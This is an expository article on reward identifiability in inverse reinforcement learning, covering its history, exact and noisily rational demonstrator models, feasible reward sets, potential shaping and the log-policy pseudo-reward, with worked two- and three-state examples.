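# Identifiability of rewards in inverse reinforcement learning, and formal guarantees in continuous state spaces

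## Inferring a reward from observed behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers an agent's reward, a numerical score for each step, from its observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead takes the reward as given and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible over time. The observed agent, called the demonstrator, may be a driver, a laboratory mouse or a firm hiring workers.

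Psychologists and economists have long inferred preferences from choices. AIhub's *understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) relates IRL to that work on revealed preference, but IRL deals with sequences of decisions, while preference elicitation typically deals with single ones. Sequences make the inference harder because someone may choose an option for its own sake or for what it leads to. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, regard separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

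### Origins

Control engineers were the first to study this problem. In a RAND Corporation memorandum, *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) took an optimal policy and its constraints as given, worked back to the criterion that the policy optimises, and found methods of solution for some simple cases. A year later, Rudolf Kalman asked whether observing the optimal controller of a linear system with a quadratic cost reveals the coefficients of that cost. *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) credits Kalman with the first detailed analysis over an infinite horizon, and lists later extensions to nonlinear costs and to several control inputs.

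Economists took up the problem in the 1970s to estimate utility functions. Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 work, as Cao and colleagues recount, concerned static choices with immediate outcomes, while Thomas Sargent studied a dynamic version in 1978 using firms' demand for labour over time. A related branch of econometrics, dynamic discrete choice, grew out of Daniel McFadden's 1973 model of one-off choices among a few options, which John Rust extended in 1987 to decisions over time. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey this branch and its machine-learning counterpart and find that the two arose independently but converged on similar mathematics.

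The machine-learning branch begins with Russell's three-page *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)* (1998). Cao and colleagues credit it with the observation that the problem is ill-posed, because many rewards fit the same behaviour. Two years later, Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* gave three algorithms, two for a fully known policy and one for a finite set of observed trajectories. It named two uses: acquiring skilled behaviour from an expert, and finding out what a natural system is optimising. It called the ill-posedness "degeneracy" and addressed it with a heuristic that chooses, among the rewards that fit, one that separates the observed policy as sharply as possible from other policies.

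### Three aims

Whether that heuristic is good enough depends on what one wants the reward for.

Behavioural cloning imitates a demonstrator without inferring a reward. It uses supervised learning on pairs of states and actions, and doesn't assume that the actions were good. IRL can also be used for imitation. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) searched for a reward as a step towards finding a policy. They showed that the policy performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward, even though the algorithm may never recover that reward.

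A more demanding aim is to find some reward that explains the behaviour, meaning one under which a stated model of the demonstrator predicts what the demonstrator did. Barnes and colleagues (2024) fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips and improved global route quality by 16 to 24%. Rawat and Rust believe this is the largest published application of IRL. The improvement is good evidence that the fitted reward works for recommending routes, but it does not test whether travellers weigh traffic, hills and scenery as the function does.

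The most demanding aim is to find the demonstrator's own reward. The classic argument for needing it is Robert Lucas's 1976 critique of econometric models. People's decision rules change when the conditions they face change, so a pattern estimated under the old conditions may not hold under new ones. Sargent (1980), in *Rational Expectations and the Reconstruction of Macroeconomics*, illustrated this with American football. A team has four attempts, or downs, to advance the ball far enough, and on the fourth it often kicks the ball away. In Sargent's example, the Houston Oilers, on fourth down in their own territory, kick 100 percent of the time one week, 93 percent the next, and so on through the season. From that record, it would be sensible to predict that they will kick next week too, even against a team they have never met. But if the league began allowing six downs, nobody who knows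 the game would still expect a kick on the fourth.

The example also shows how the demonstrator's own reward differs from one that merely explains the observed behaviour. A reward for kicking on fourth down and a reward for winning both fit Houston's behaviour under the old rule perfectly. Under the new rule, the reward for kicking wrongly predicts more kicking, while the reward for winning correctly predicts what Houston does.

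The difference matters to economists in practice. Denmark has long taxed new cars at one of the highest rates in the world, and the rate has varied little, which makes it hard to extrapolate the effect of a cut from past data. Rawat and Rust report that Gillingham and colleagues (2022) estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then computed what would happen under others. In their model, combining a lower tax on new cars with a higher tax on fuel makes most citizens better off, raises revenue and reduces carbon dioxide emissions. These predictions are only as credible as the claim that the estimated preferences are the owners' own. Rawat and Rust also note that where past policies varied enough, a purely statistical model can predict the effects of some further changes, though it cannot be used to determine whether people are better off.

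Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept mimicry as a reasonable objective, but they also want an interpretable account of the behaviour and a reward that transfers to new settings. The demonstrator's own reward would serve all three purposes, provided one also knows how the demonstrator turns rewards into actions. Successful imitation does not guarantee that the inferred reward will explain the behaviour or transfer.

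### Environment, reward and value

The theory needs a few definitions. An *environment*, in Amin and Singh's usage, is a Markov decision process without its reward. It consists of a set of states s, a set of actions a, transition probabilities and a discount factor:

E = (S, A, T, γ), where T(s′|s,a) is the probability of landing in s′ after action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The *discount factor* γ, with 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so at γ = 0.5 a reward of 8 two steps ahead counts for 0.5² × 8 = 2 now. The *reward* r(s,a) is the number the demonstrator receives for taking action a in state s. A *state-only reward* has the form r(s). In some papers the reward also depends on the next state, but in a fixed environment averaging over next states reduces it to r(s,a).

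A *policy* π(a|s) is the probability of choosing action a in state s; a deterministic policy puts probability 1 on a single action. The *value function* of a policy is the discounted reward that it collects on average from a starting state:

V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The *action value* is the same quantity when the first action is a and the policy takes over afterwards:

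Q_π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V_π(s′).

Without a subscript, V and Q stand for the values of the best possible policy. *Bellman optimality* ties them together:

V(s) = max_a Q(s,a), with Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′).

The best action in state s maximises the immediate reward plus the discounted best value obtainable afterwards. Because γ is below 1, exactly one function V solves the equation.

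### Two models of the demonstrator

To run the inference backwards one needs an assumption about how rewards produce actions. The *exact optimiser* only ever chooses an action with the highest action value:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q(s,a) = max_a′ Q(s,a′).

When two actions tie for best, either one or any mixture of them is optimal. Ties are rare, so an exact optimiser typically takes a single action in each state. In real data, however, different people in the same recorded state do different things, and a model that gives all but one action probability zero cannot account for that. Cao and colleagues also point out that the optimal policy does not vary smoothly with the reward, so a small change in r can leave the policy unchanged or switch it to a completely different action.

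The *noisily rational* demonstrator, also called entropy-regularised, chooses better actions more often and every action sometimes:

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/λ) / Σ_a′ exp(Q(s,a′)/λ).

The number λ > 0 sets the amount of randomness. A large λ pushes the choice towards a uniform draw, and as λ shrinks to 0 the demonstrator becomes an exact optimiser. The action value keeps its earlier form, but a "log-sum-exp" replaces the maximum in the value function:

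V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ).

Combining the two formulas gives λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). An action's log-probability therefore measures how far its value Q(s,a) falls below V(s). Most of what can be proved about this demonstrator starts from this identity.

These formulas follow from an optimisation problem in which the demonstrator receives, at each step, r plus a bonus of λ times the entropy of the policy in the current state, −Σ_a π(a|s) log π(a|s). The bonus is zero when the policy always picks the same action in that state and largest when all actions are equally likely. The policy above maximises the discounted total of reward and bonus.

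Rawat and Rust, writing as economists, see no clear reason why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour. In their tradition, the demonstrator is an exact optimiser who sees something the observer does not. Each action carries a private shock ε(a), and the demonstrator picks the action with the largest Q(s,a) + ε(a). If the shocks follow a type 1 extreme value (Gumbel) distribution with scale λ, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. Matějka and McKay (2015) offer a third derivation, from the cost of acquiring information about the options, though they model only a single choice. The entropy and private-shock interpretations give the same formulas, so behaviour alone cannot distinguish them. But r means something different under private shocks, where it is only the part of the demonstrator's reward that an observer could in principle tabulate.

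### Estimation and identification

An observer of real behaviour faces two separate difficulties. One is statistical. Nobody hands over π and T; one sees a *trajectory*, a record of states and actions, and has to estimate them. With finitely many states, Cao and colleagues do it by counting:

estimated π(a|s) = (times the demonstrator took a in s) / (visits to s)

estimated T(s′|s,a) = (times a in s led to s′) / (times the demonstrator took a in s).

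Both estimates converge to the truth if every state-action pair keeps recurring. A noisily rational demonstrator guarantees this if every state can be reached from every other, because it tries every action with positive probability. An exact optimiser never takes an action it values less than another, so its trajectories don't show where such actions lead, and the observer must learn those transitions some other way. Counting also fails when states form a continuum, because the demonstrator may never visit the same state twice.

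The other difficulty is identification, which more data of the same kind does not resolve. The *feasible reward set* is the set of all rewards under which the assumed model of the demonstrator predicts the observed policy. Even when π and T are known exactly, this set always has more than one member, because adding a constant to r, for instance, does not change behaviour. The question is then how much the members can differ. A reward is *identifiable up to equivalence* if any two members of the set differ only by a stated class of transformations, such as adding a constant. If the demonstrator does not behave as the model assumes, which is called *misspecification*, the set may not contain the true reward.

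### A two-state example

A very small case makes these quantities concrete. The environment has two states, L and R, and two actions with certain outcomes: "stay" keeps the demonstrator where it is and "move" takes it to the other state. The discount factor is γ = 0.5. The demonstrator is noisily rational with λ = 1, and the observed policy favours ending up in R:

| State | Action | Next state | Observed probability |
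|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | L | 0.2 |
| L | move | R | 0.8 |
| R | stay | R | 0.8 |
| R | move | L | 0.2 |

An exact optimiser would mix the two actions like this only if they had equal value. The natural counterpart here is the deterministic policy that always moves in L and always stays in R.

With λ = 1, the difference between the values of two actions in the same state is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The policy therefore fixes Q(L,move) − Q(L,stay) = log(0.8/0.2) = log 4 ≈ 1.386, and likewise Q(R,stay) − Q(R,move) ≈ 1.386.

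Is there a reward that produces these numbers? Try one that pays 1.386 for any action that ends in R and nothing for any action that ends in L. Both states then offer the same two options on the same terms, so they share a single value V, and the log-sum-exp formula gives

V = log( exp(0.5V) + 4 exp(0.5V) ) = log 5 + 0.5V, hence V = 2 log 5 ≈ 3.219.

The action that ends in R has value 1.386 + 0.5 × 3.219 ≈ 2.996, and the action that ends in L has value 1.609. The values differ by 1.386, as they should, so the demonstrator heads for R with probability 0.8.

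So this reward for getting to R explains the behaviour. A reward for being in R also explains it, giving 2.773 for every step that begins in R, whatever the action, and nothing for steps that begin in L. We can estimate the probability of moving with a standard error of 0.04 from a hundred visits to L, and 0.004 from ten thousand, but no number of visits will distinguish between the two rewards.

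## What optimal behaviour reveals about the reward

If the demonstrator is an exact optimiser and the observer knows both its policy and the transition probabilities, there is nothing left to estimate, so any ambiguity about the reward is a failure of identification. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* characterises all the rewards under which such a policy is optimal. The simplest version of the result assumes finitely many states, one demonstrated action in each, and a reward that depends only on the state.

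### Ng and Russell's condition

The reward is a column vector r with one entry per state. For each action a, P_a is the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is T(s′|s,a), so every row sums to 1. In each state, a1 denotes the action the demonstrator takes. This loses no generality, because a label can refer to different actions in different states, and it makes P_a1 the transition matrix of the demonstrator's policy.

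The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out for students, starts from the value of the demonstrated policy:

V = r + γP_a1 V, hence V = (I − γP_a1)^(-1) r.

The inverse of I − γP_a1 exists because γ is below 1. It equals I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …, and its (s, s′) entry is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ starting from s.

The policy is optimal exactly when no other action in any state does better, with the policy taking over afterwards. If no such deviation pays, V solves the Bellman optimality equation, and that equation has only one solution. So we need, for every action a and in every state,

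r + γP_a1 V ≥ r + γP_a V.

The immediate reward is the same on both sides because it doesn't depend on the action. Cancelling it, dividing by γ (assumed positive) and substituting for V gives Ng and Russell's condition:

(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) r ≥ 0 for every a other than a1.

With n states and k actions, this gives n(k − 1) linear inequalities. If they all hold strictly, the demonstrated policy is the only optimal one. An equality means that another action is as good as the demonstrated one.

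In the two-state example, the deterministic demonstrator moves when in L and stays when in R. Action a1 therefore always ends in R, and the alternative, a2, always ends in L. With γ = 0.5, and with semicolons separating the rows,

P_a1 = [0 1; 0 1], P_a2 = [1 0; 1 0], (I − 0.5P_a1)^(-1) = [1 1; 0 2].

The values are V(L) = r(L) + r(R) and V(R) = 2r(R). Both rows of the condition reduce to r(R) − r(L) ≥ 0. The policy determines only the sign of the difference between the two rewards, so a demonstrator who strongly prefers R behaves exactly like one who barely prefers it.

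### Why indifference always fits

All the inequalities have zero on the right-hand side, so any non-negative multiple of a solution is also a solution, and so is the sum of any two solutions. The solutions therefore form a convex cone. In the two-state example, this cone is the half-plane where r(R) is at least r(L).

The cone contains every constant reward. If r equals c in every state, then V equals c/(1 − γ) in every state, so all actions lead to the same expected value and the left-hand side of the condition is zero. Every policy is optimal under a constant reward, including the observed one, so the observed behaviour is always consistent with a demonstrator who is indifferent between outcomes.

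Amin and Singh show that watching the same demonstrator in further environments does not help with this. They add that an algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifferent demonstrators would have to fail on some others, since an indifferent demonstrator can behave like one who cares. A thousand moves to R in a row would be strong evidence against indifference if an indifferent demonstrator tossed a coin at every step, but that is an extra assumption, because the exact-optimiser model does not specify how the demonstrator breaks ties.

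### Constants and scale

Indifference is an extreme case, but large families of rewards that do express a preference also fit the same policy. We start with r(L) = 0 and r(R) = 1, which gives V(L) = 1 and V(R) = 2.

Adding 5 to both rewards gives V(L) = 11 and V(R) = 12. Every value rises by 5/(1 − γ) = 10, so the ranking of actions stays the same. This relies on the process never ending. If the demonstrator could end it, a large positive constant would be a reason to keep it going.

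Multiplying both rewards by 1,000 gives V(L) = 1,000 and V(R) = 2,000, and the demonstrator still heads for R. The multiplier has to be positive, because multiplying by −1 makes L the better state.

Amin and Singh regard these two ambiguities as superficial, like the choice between dollars and cents. They remove both by shifting and rescaling every non-constant reward so that its lowest entry is 0 and its highest is 1. For example, (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Two state-only rewards lead to the same optimal behaviour in every environment exactly when their rescaled versions are equal. Any other difference between state-only rewards would change the optimal behaviour in some environment, so observing the demonstrator in several environments can help identify the reward.

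### Potential shaping

A further ambiguity appears when the reward may depend on the action or the next state. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) studied it in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* while working on the design of learning agents. Designers often add bonuses to a reward to guide an agent while it learns, but they want the best policy to stay the same. A bonus for every step towards a goal can change the best policy, because an agent that pays no penalty for stepping away can collect the bonus repeatedly by going round in circles.

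Potential shaping avoids this. Choose any function Φ of the state, the "potential", and for each transition from s to s′ add the bonus

F(s,s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

The theorem has two parts:

- Adding F leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever the transition probabilities and the original reward.
- For any bonus that does not have this form, there are transition probabilities and a reward for which adding it changes the optimal behaviour.

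To prove the first part, add up the discounted bonuses along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀).

Each later potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel, and the last term shrinks to zero as the trajectory grows longer. The total bonus therefore depends only on the starting state. From any given state, it shifts the value of every policy by the same amount, so it doesn't change their ranking.

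*Policy invariance under reward transformations* states the second part as a necessary condition for invariance, and proving it needs a construction. Let F(s,s′) be a bonus that is not of the shaping form, and let z be any state. Some potential Φ satisfies γΦ(z) − Φ(s) = F(s,z) for every state s. Subtracting the corresponding shaping bonus from F changes no optimal policy, by the first part, and leaves a remainder that is zero on every transition into z. Since F is not a shaping bonus, the remainder has some non-zero value d on at least one transition, say from x to y.

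Suppose every action leads to z, except one action in x that leads to y, and the demonstrator's own reward is −d/2 for that action and zero for everything else. The bonus effectively raises that action's value from −d/2 to +d/2, so the best choice in x changes. A similar construction, with two actions that lead to the same state, covers bonuses that also depend on the action.

In the two-state example, take Φ(L) = 0 and Φ(R) = 4, and start again from a reward of 1 for being in R:

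| State | Action | Original reward | Bonus | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| L | move | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| R | stay | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| R | move | 1 | −4 | −3 |

Under the shaped reward, the demonstrator loses 1 at every step it spends in R, but it still goes there and stays, because leaving loses 3. In both states, the better action is better by 0.5, as it was before shaping. An analyst who found the shaped reward might well conclude that the demonstrator dislikes R.

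In the earlier version of the example, the reward for getting to R and the reward for being in R fitted the same noisy behaviour. These two rewards also differ by shaping, with a potential Φ of 0 in L and −2.773 in R. Adding a constant c to every reward is shaping too, with Φ equal to −c/(1 − γ) in every state.

### Changes too small to alter the best action

Cao and colleagues point out that shaping does not account for all the rewards that fit a single policy in a single environment. An optimal policy shows which action is best but not by how much, so the values of the other actions can change freely as long as none exceeds the value of the best action.

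We can add a third state, M, to the example and let the demonstrator go from any state to any other in one step. If it always goes to R, Ng and Russell's condition requires only that r(R) be at least as large as both r(L) and r(M). With r(L) = 0 and r(R) = 1, r(M) could be 0.2, 0.9 or −50. Changing r(M) from one of these values to another is not a constant shift, a rescaling or a shaping bonus. The change would matter if R became unavailable, because the demonstrator would go to M if r(M) = 0.2 but to L if r(M) = −50.

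An extreme reward of this kind exists for any deterministic policy. It gives 1 for the action the demonstrator takes in each state and 0 for every other action. The demonstrator then gets the maximum reward at every step, so its policy is optimal. The reward for kicking on fourth down is an example. Cao and colleagues allow any positive numbers in place of the 1s, but if these are very unequal, the policy can stop being optimal. If staying in L gives 0.1 and staying in R gives 10, a demonstrator who stays in L is no longer optimal, because it would get more reward by moving to R.

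Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, give a formula for every reward that fits. A reward r(s,a) makes the demonstrated policy optimal exactly when

r(s,a) = V(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′) − ζ(s,a)

for some function V of the state and some ζ that is zero for actions the demonstrator takes and non-negative for the rest. The part with V is a shaping bonus with potential −V. The part with ζ is the shortfall of each untaken action, and behaviour places no upper limit on it. In the shaped example above, V(L) = 1, V(R) = −2, and ζ is 0.5 for both untaken actions.

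With n states, k actions and a deterministic policy, V contributes n free numbers and ζ contributes n(k − 1). The total is nk, the same as the number of entries in r, so observing the policy doesn't fix any of these numbers. It only requires that the shortfalls not be negative.

### Choosing one reward by margin or size

Most algorithms have to return a single reward, so they need a rule for choosing one from the cone. The heuristic in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* maximises the margin by which the demonstrated action wins, with a penalty on large rewards:

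maximise Σ_s min_{a≠a1} [(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)^(-1) r](s) − κ Σ_s |r(s)|

subject to Ng and Russell's condition and |r(s)| ≤ r_max.

For each state, the first sum contains the difference in value between the states reached by the demonstrated action and those reached by the best alternative. The bound r_max is needed because doubling a reward also doubles these margins, so without a bound they could grow indefinitely. The weight κ ≥ 0 sets how strongly the rule favours rewards that are small, or zero in many states. Introducing an auxiliary variable for each minimum and absolute value turns the problem into a linear program, which standard software solves quickly.

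Applying this to the three-state example with r_max = 1 gives a different answer for different values of κ:

| Penalty weight κ | r(L) | r(M) | r(R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1.5 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| between 1.5 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| above 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The demonstrator behaves the same way in all three rows, but depending on a number the analyst sets, it appears to dislike L and M, to be neutral about them, or to care about nothing. The inferred rewards for L and M are also equal in every row, although the demonstrator's behaviour gives no evidence of how the two compare.

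One can also fix the margin and minimise the size of the reward. Komanduru and Honorio proposed a rule of this type in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), adapting it from support vector machines, a standard method for separating data into classes. If the margin in the two-state example must be at least 1 and we minimise the sum of absolute rewards, (0, 1), (−1, 0) and every point on the line between them tie. Minimising the sum of squared rewards instead gives (−0.5, 0.5).

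These rules are conventions, because the observed behaviour does not support one choice over another. Every reward that strictly satisfies the inequalities predicts the demonstrated policy with certainty, so observing that policy cannot make any of them more likely relative to the others. In lecture slides on the linear program, Martin justifies preferring small rewards by calling them more natural. That might be true of some demonstrators, but we would have to learn it from something other than the observed policy.

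A reward with a wide margin is a sensible choice for imitation because it will probably still lead to the demonstrated policy if the transition probabilities are slightly wrong, while one with a narrow margin may not. But it is a poor guide to the demonstrator's own reward. A commuter who optimises exactly will take the better of two routes every day even if she finds them almost equally good, and the widest-margin rule would imply that she strongly dislikes the other.

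### Reporting the whole feasible set

Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) treat an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm as a function that picks one reward from the feasible set, and they study the whole set instead. According to *Reward Compatibility* (2025), this idea was already implicit in Ng and Russell's work, and their paper was the first to analyse how many samples it takes to estimate the set when the learner gathers its own data. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) takes this approach without requiring an optimal demonstrator.

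If the model of the demonstrator is correct, the set is certain to contain the true reward, whereas no rule for picking a single member is certain to pick it. The set also shows which comparisons between states the behaviour determines. In the three-state example, every member ranks R at least as high as L and M, but the members differ in how they rank L against M. A designer who wants a robot to act when R is unavailable needs a single ranking of L and M, so somebody still has to choose one.

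In practice, one has to compute the set of rewards from estimated policies and transitions. Metelli and colleagues call the estimated set close to the true one if every reward in each set is near some reward in the other. The policy matters only through which actions the demonstrator takes, not how often, since all of them are optimal. For every true reward to be near an estimated one, the policy estimate only has to identify one of the demonstrator's actions in each state. For every estimated reward to be near a true one, it has to identify all of them, which is harder when the demonstrator randomises among several.

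Small errors in the transition probabilities cause only small errors in the inferred rewards, as long as rewards may depend on the action. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023) prove this in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* for problems with a fixed number of steps and rewards between −1 and 1. They also show that this fails when rewards may depend only on the state, or when they must favour the demonstrated action over the alternatives by a minimum margin.

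In a two-step version of their state-only counterexample, the demonstrator picks an action that leads to R with probability 0.501 and to L otherwise, over one that leads to each with probability 0.5. With a state-only reward, this choice implies that R is at least as good as L. If the observer estimates the first probability as 0.499, the same choice implies that L is at least as good as R. A true reward of 1 for R and −1 for L is then at a distance of 1 from the nearest reward in the estimated set, however small the estimation error. If rewards may depend on the action, adding a bonus of 0.002 for the demonstrated action to the true reward is enough to make that action optimal under the estimate.

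## What noisily rational behaviour reveals about the reward

The action frequencies of a noisily rational demonstrator show how much better one action is than another, which an exact optimiser's choices do not. For any λ, the relation used in the two-state example becomes

λ log( π(a|s) / π(b|s) ) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

An observer who knows λ can compute the left-hand side from the frequencies. Econometricians call this step Hotz–Miller inversion, after a 1993 paper by Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller.

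In the three-state example, an exact optimiser that always went to R gave no evidence of how L and M compare. Suppose instead that the demonstrator is noisily rational with λ = 1 and, from every state, goes to R 90% of the time, to M 8% and to L 2%. Going to M is then worth log 4 ≈ 1.386 more than going to L, and going to R is worth log 11.25 ≈ 2.420 more than going to M.

Without noise, a constant reward is consistent with any behaviour. The noisy model also removes this problem, because it predicts that a demonstrator with a constant reward takes all actions equally often, so any other frequencies rule that reward out.

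The frequencies still don't separate the immediate reward from the discounted value of what follows.

### The theorem and its proof

Cao and colleagues work out exactly how much this leaves open. Fix the environment and λ, and take any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Then choose any function v of the state. Exactly one reward makes π the demonstrator's policy and v its value function:

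r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) + v(s).

For a given policy π and function v, at most one reward can both produce π and have v as its value function. Every noisily rational demonstrator satisfies λ log π(a|s) = Q(s,a) − V(s). Substituting v for V and r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′) for Q(s,a), then solving for r, gives r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) v(s′). Every reward has a value function, so every reward that fits the policy has this form for some v.

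It remains to check that the reward built in this way really does have v as its value function. Let V be the value function it actually has. V solves the log-sum-exp equation

V(s) = λ log Σ_a exp( [r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) V(s′)] / λ ).

Substituting the formula for r, and writing g(s) = [V(s) − v(s)]/λ for the discrepancy, turns this into

exp(g(s)) = Σ_a π(a|s) exp( γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) g(s′) ).

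To show that g is zero in every state, Cao and colleagues use Jensen's inequality, which implies that the exponential of an average is never larger than the average of the exponentials.

1. Consider a state where g takes its smallest value, g_min. The right-hand side is an average of exponentials with weights π(a|s). By Jensen's inequality it is at least the exponential of γ times the average of g over actions and next states, and that average cannot be below g_min. So exp(g_min) ≥ exp(γ g_min), which means g_min ≥ γ g_min. Since γ is below 1, g_min cannot be negative.
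2. Consider a state where g takes its largest value, g_max. Applying Jensen's inequality to the average over next states shows that the right-hand side is at most the average of exp(γ g(s′)), which is at most exp(γ g_max). So g_max ≤ γ g_max, and g_max cannot be positive.
3. The smallest value of g is at least 0 and the largest is at most 0, so g is zero everywhere and V = v. The probability that the demonstrator takes action a is then exp([Q(s,a) − v(s)]/λ), which equals π(a|s) by the construction of r.

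The same bounds follow without Jensen's inequality, because every exponent on the right is γ times an average of g and so lies between γ g_min and γ g_max. Discounting is essential, because with γ = 1 the first step would give only g_min ≥ g_min.

### How many numbers stay free

With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries. The action probabilities in each state sum to 1, so the policy has n(k − 1) independent entries. The remaining n degrees of freedom in the reward are the values v(s).

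For the exact optimiser, all nk numbers were free, subject only to inequalities. The formula of Metelli and colleagues for that case has the same two terms in the value function, but has an unknown shortfall ζ(s,a) in place of the −λ log π(a|s) here. Noise lets the observer measure these shortfalls. Even the most frequent action now has a positive shortfall, because V includes the entropy bonus or, if the noise comes from private shocks, the benefit of choosing after seeing them.

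If two rewards fit the same policy and have value functions v₁ and v₂, their difference is

[v₁(s) − v₂(s)] − γ Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) [v₁(s′) − v₂(s′)],

which is a potential-shaping bonus with potential v₂ − v₁. With λ known, then, the reward is identifiable up to potential shaping. Rescaling no longer preserves the fit, and neither do arbitrary changes to actions the demonstrator avoids.

Economists found this result first. In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) attributes it to a 2002 paper on dynamic discrete choice by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar, and treats Cao and colleagues' theorem as its counterpart for entropy-regularised demonstrators. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result to general state and action spaces.

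Cao and colleagues also tested the inference numerically on a randomly generated environment with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. They gave the algorithm the exact policy and transition probabilities, so there was no sampling error, and searched from six random starting points for a reward and a value function that reproduced the policy. Each search matched the action probabilities to within errors on the order of 0.0001 but found the wrong reward. This is expected because the reward has 50 entries and the policy fixes only 40 numbers, so the starting point determines the other 10.

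Restricting the reward to a simple family reduces but does not remove the ambiguity about which reward explains the behaviour. Cao and colleagues consider a real-valued state and action, linear dynamics with Gaussian noise, and a reward that is quadratic in the state and action and so has six coefficients. The demonstrator's action is normally distributed with a mean that is linear in the state, so three numbers describe the policy: a slope, an intercept and a variance. This leaves three of the reward's coefficients free, corresponding to the three coefficients of a quadratic value function.

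The result also assumes that only the reward and the noise shape the behaviour. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that identifiability up to shaping fails when a safety constraint limits the demonstrator's behaviour. Suppose two actions give rewards of 0 and 2 and neither affects the future. With λ = 1, an unconstrained demonstrator would take the better action 88% of the time. If a constraint caps this at 70%, the demonstrator takes it exactly 70% of the time, and would do so for any reward difference above log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.847. The behaviour therefore gives only a lower bound on the difference, the same kind of one-sided inequality that an exact optimiser's behaviour gives.

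### The log-policy as a reward

Setting v to zero everywhere gives the simplest reward that fits:

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s).

Under this reward every state has the same value, so the demonstrator has no reason to look ahead. It takes an action often only because that action's immediate reward is high.

The formula contains neither the transition probabilities nor the discount factor. The log-policy therefore explains the observed policy at any discount factor, so an observer cannot infer from the policy alone how patient the demonstrator is. A reward of this form also explains any policy that gives every action positive probability. No set of action frequencies from a single environment can contradict the hypothesis that the demonstrator is noisily rational, unless the observer restricts the reward.

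In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) prove that the log-policy, although chosen as a reward for convenience, gives the correct difference in value between any two policies, provided that the transition probabilities and the discount factor stay the same. They call it a pseudo-reward. The result holds because replacing the true reward with the log-policy changes the value of every policy by the same amount, through the same cancellation that underlies potential shaping.

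We can check this in the two-state example, where γ = 0.5 and the demonstrator heads for R with probability 0.8. If the reward is the log-policy, always heading for R gives log 0.8 at each step, for a total of −0.446, and always heading for L gives a total of −3.219. The difference is 2.773. If the reward is instead 1.386 for getting to R, the totals are 2.773 and 0, so the difference is the same.

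The log-policy also predicts what the demonstrator will do after losing an option, again with the other transitions unchanged. If the demonstrator in the three-state example can no longer go to R, every reward that fits its earlier behaviour predicts that it will go to M 80% of the time and to L 20%. For the exact optimiser, rewards that fitted equally well led to different predictions about whether it would go to M or L.

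The log-policy is one convenient choice of reward. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes another, using least squares to pick a member of the feasible reward set so that an estimator has a definite target to converge to. Both choices are conventions, like the margin rules for an exact optimiser.

### Two rewards for one policy

The theorem gives a way to construct rewards that fit. The table applies it to the two-state example with λ = 1 and γ = 0.5, first with v = 0 in both states, then with v = 0 in L and v = 4 in R.

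| State | Action | Observed probability | r for v = (0, 0) | Q for v = (0, 0) | r for v = (0, 4) | Q for v = (0, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | stay | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 | −1.609 |
| L | move | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.223 | −2.223 | −0.223 |
| R | stay | 0.8 | −0.223 | −0.223 | 1.777 | 3.777 |
| R | move | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.609 | 2.391 | 2.391 |

The first reward is the log-policy. For the second, the formula gives, for example, a reward of log 0.8 − 0.5 × 4 + 4 = 1.777 for staying in R. Adding the discounted value of being in R next, 0.5 × 4, gives an action value of 3.777.

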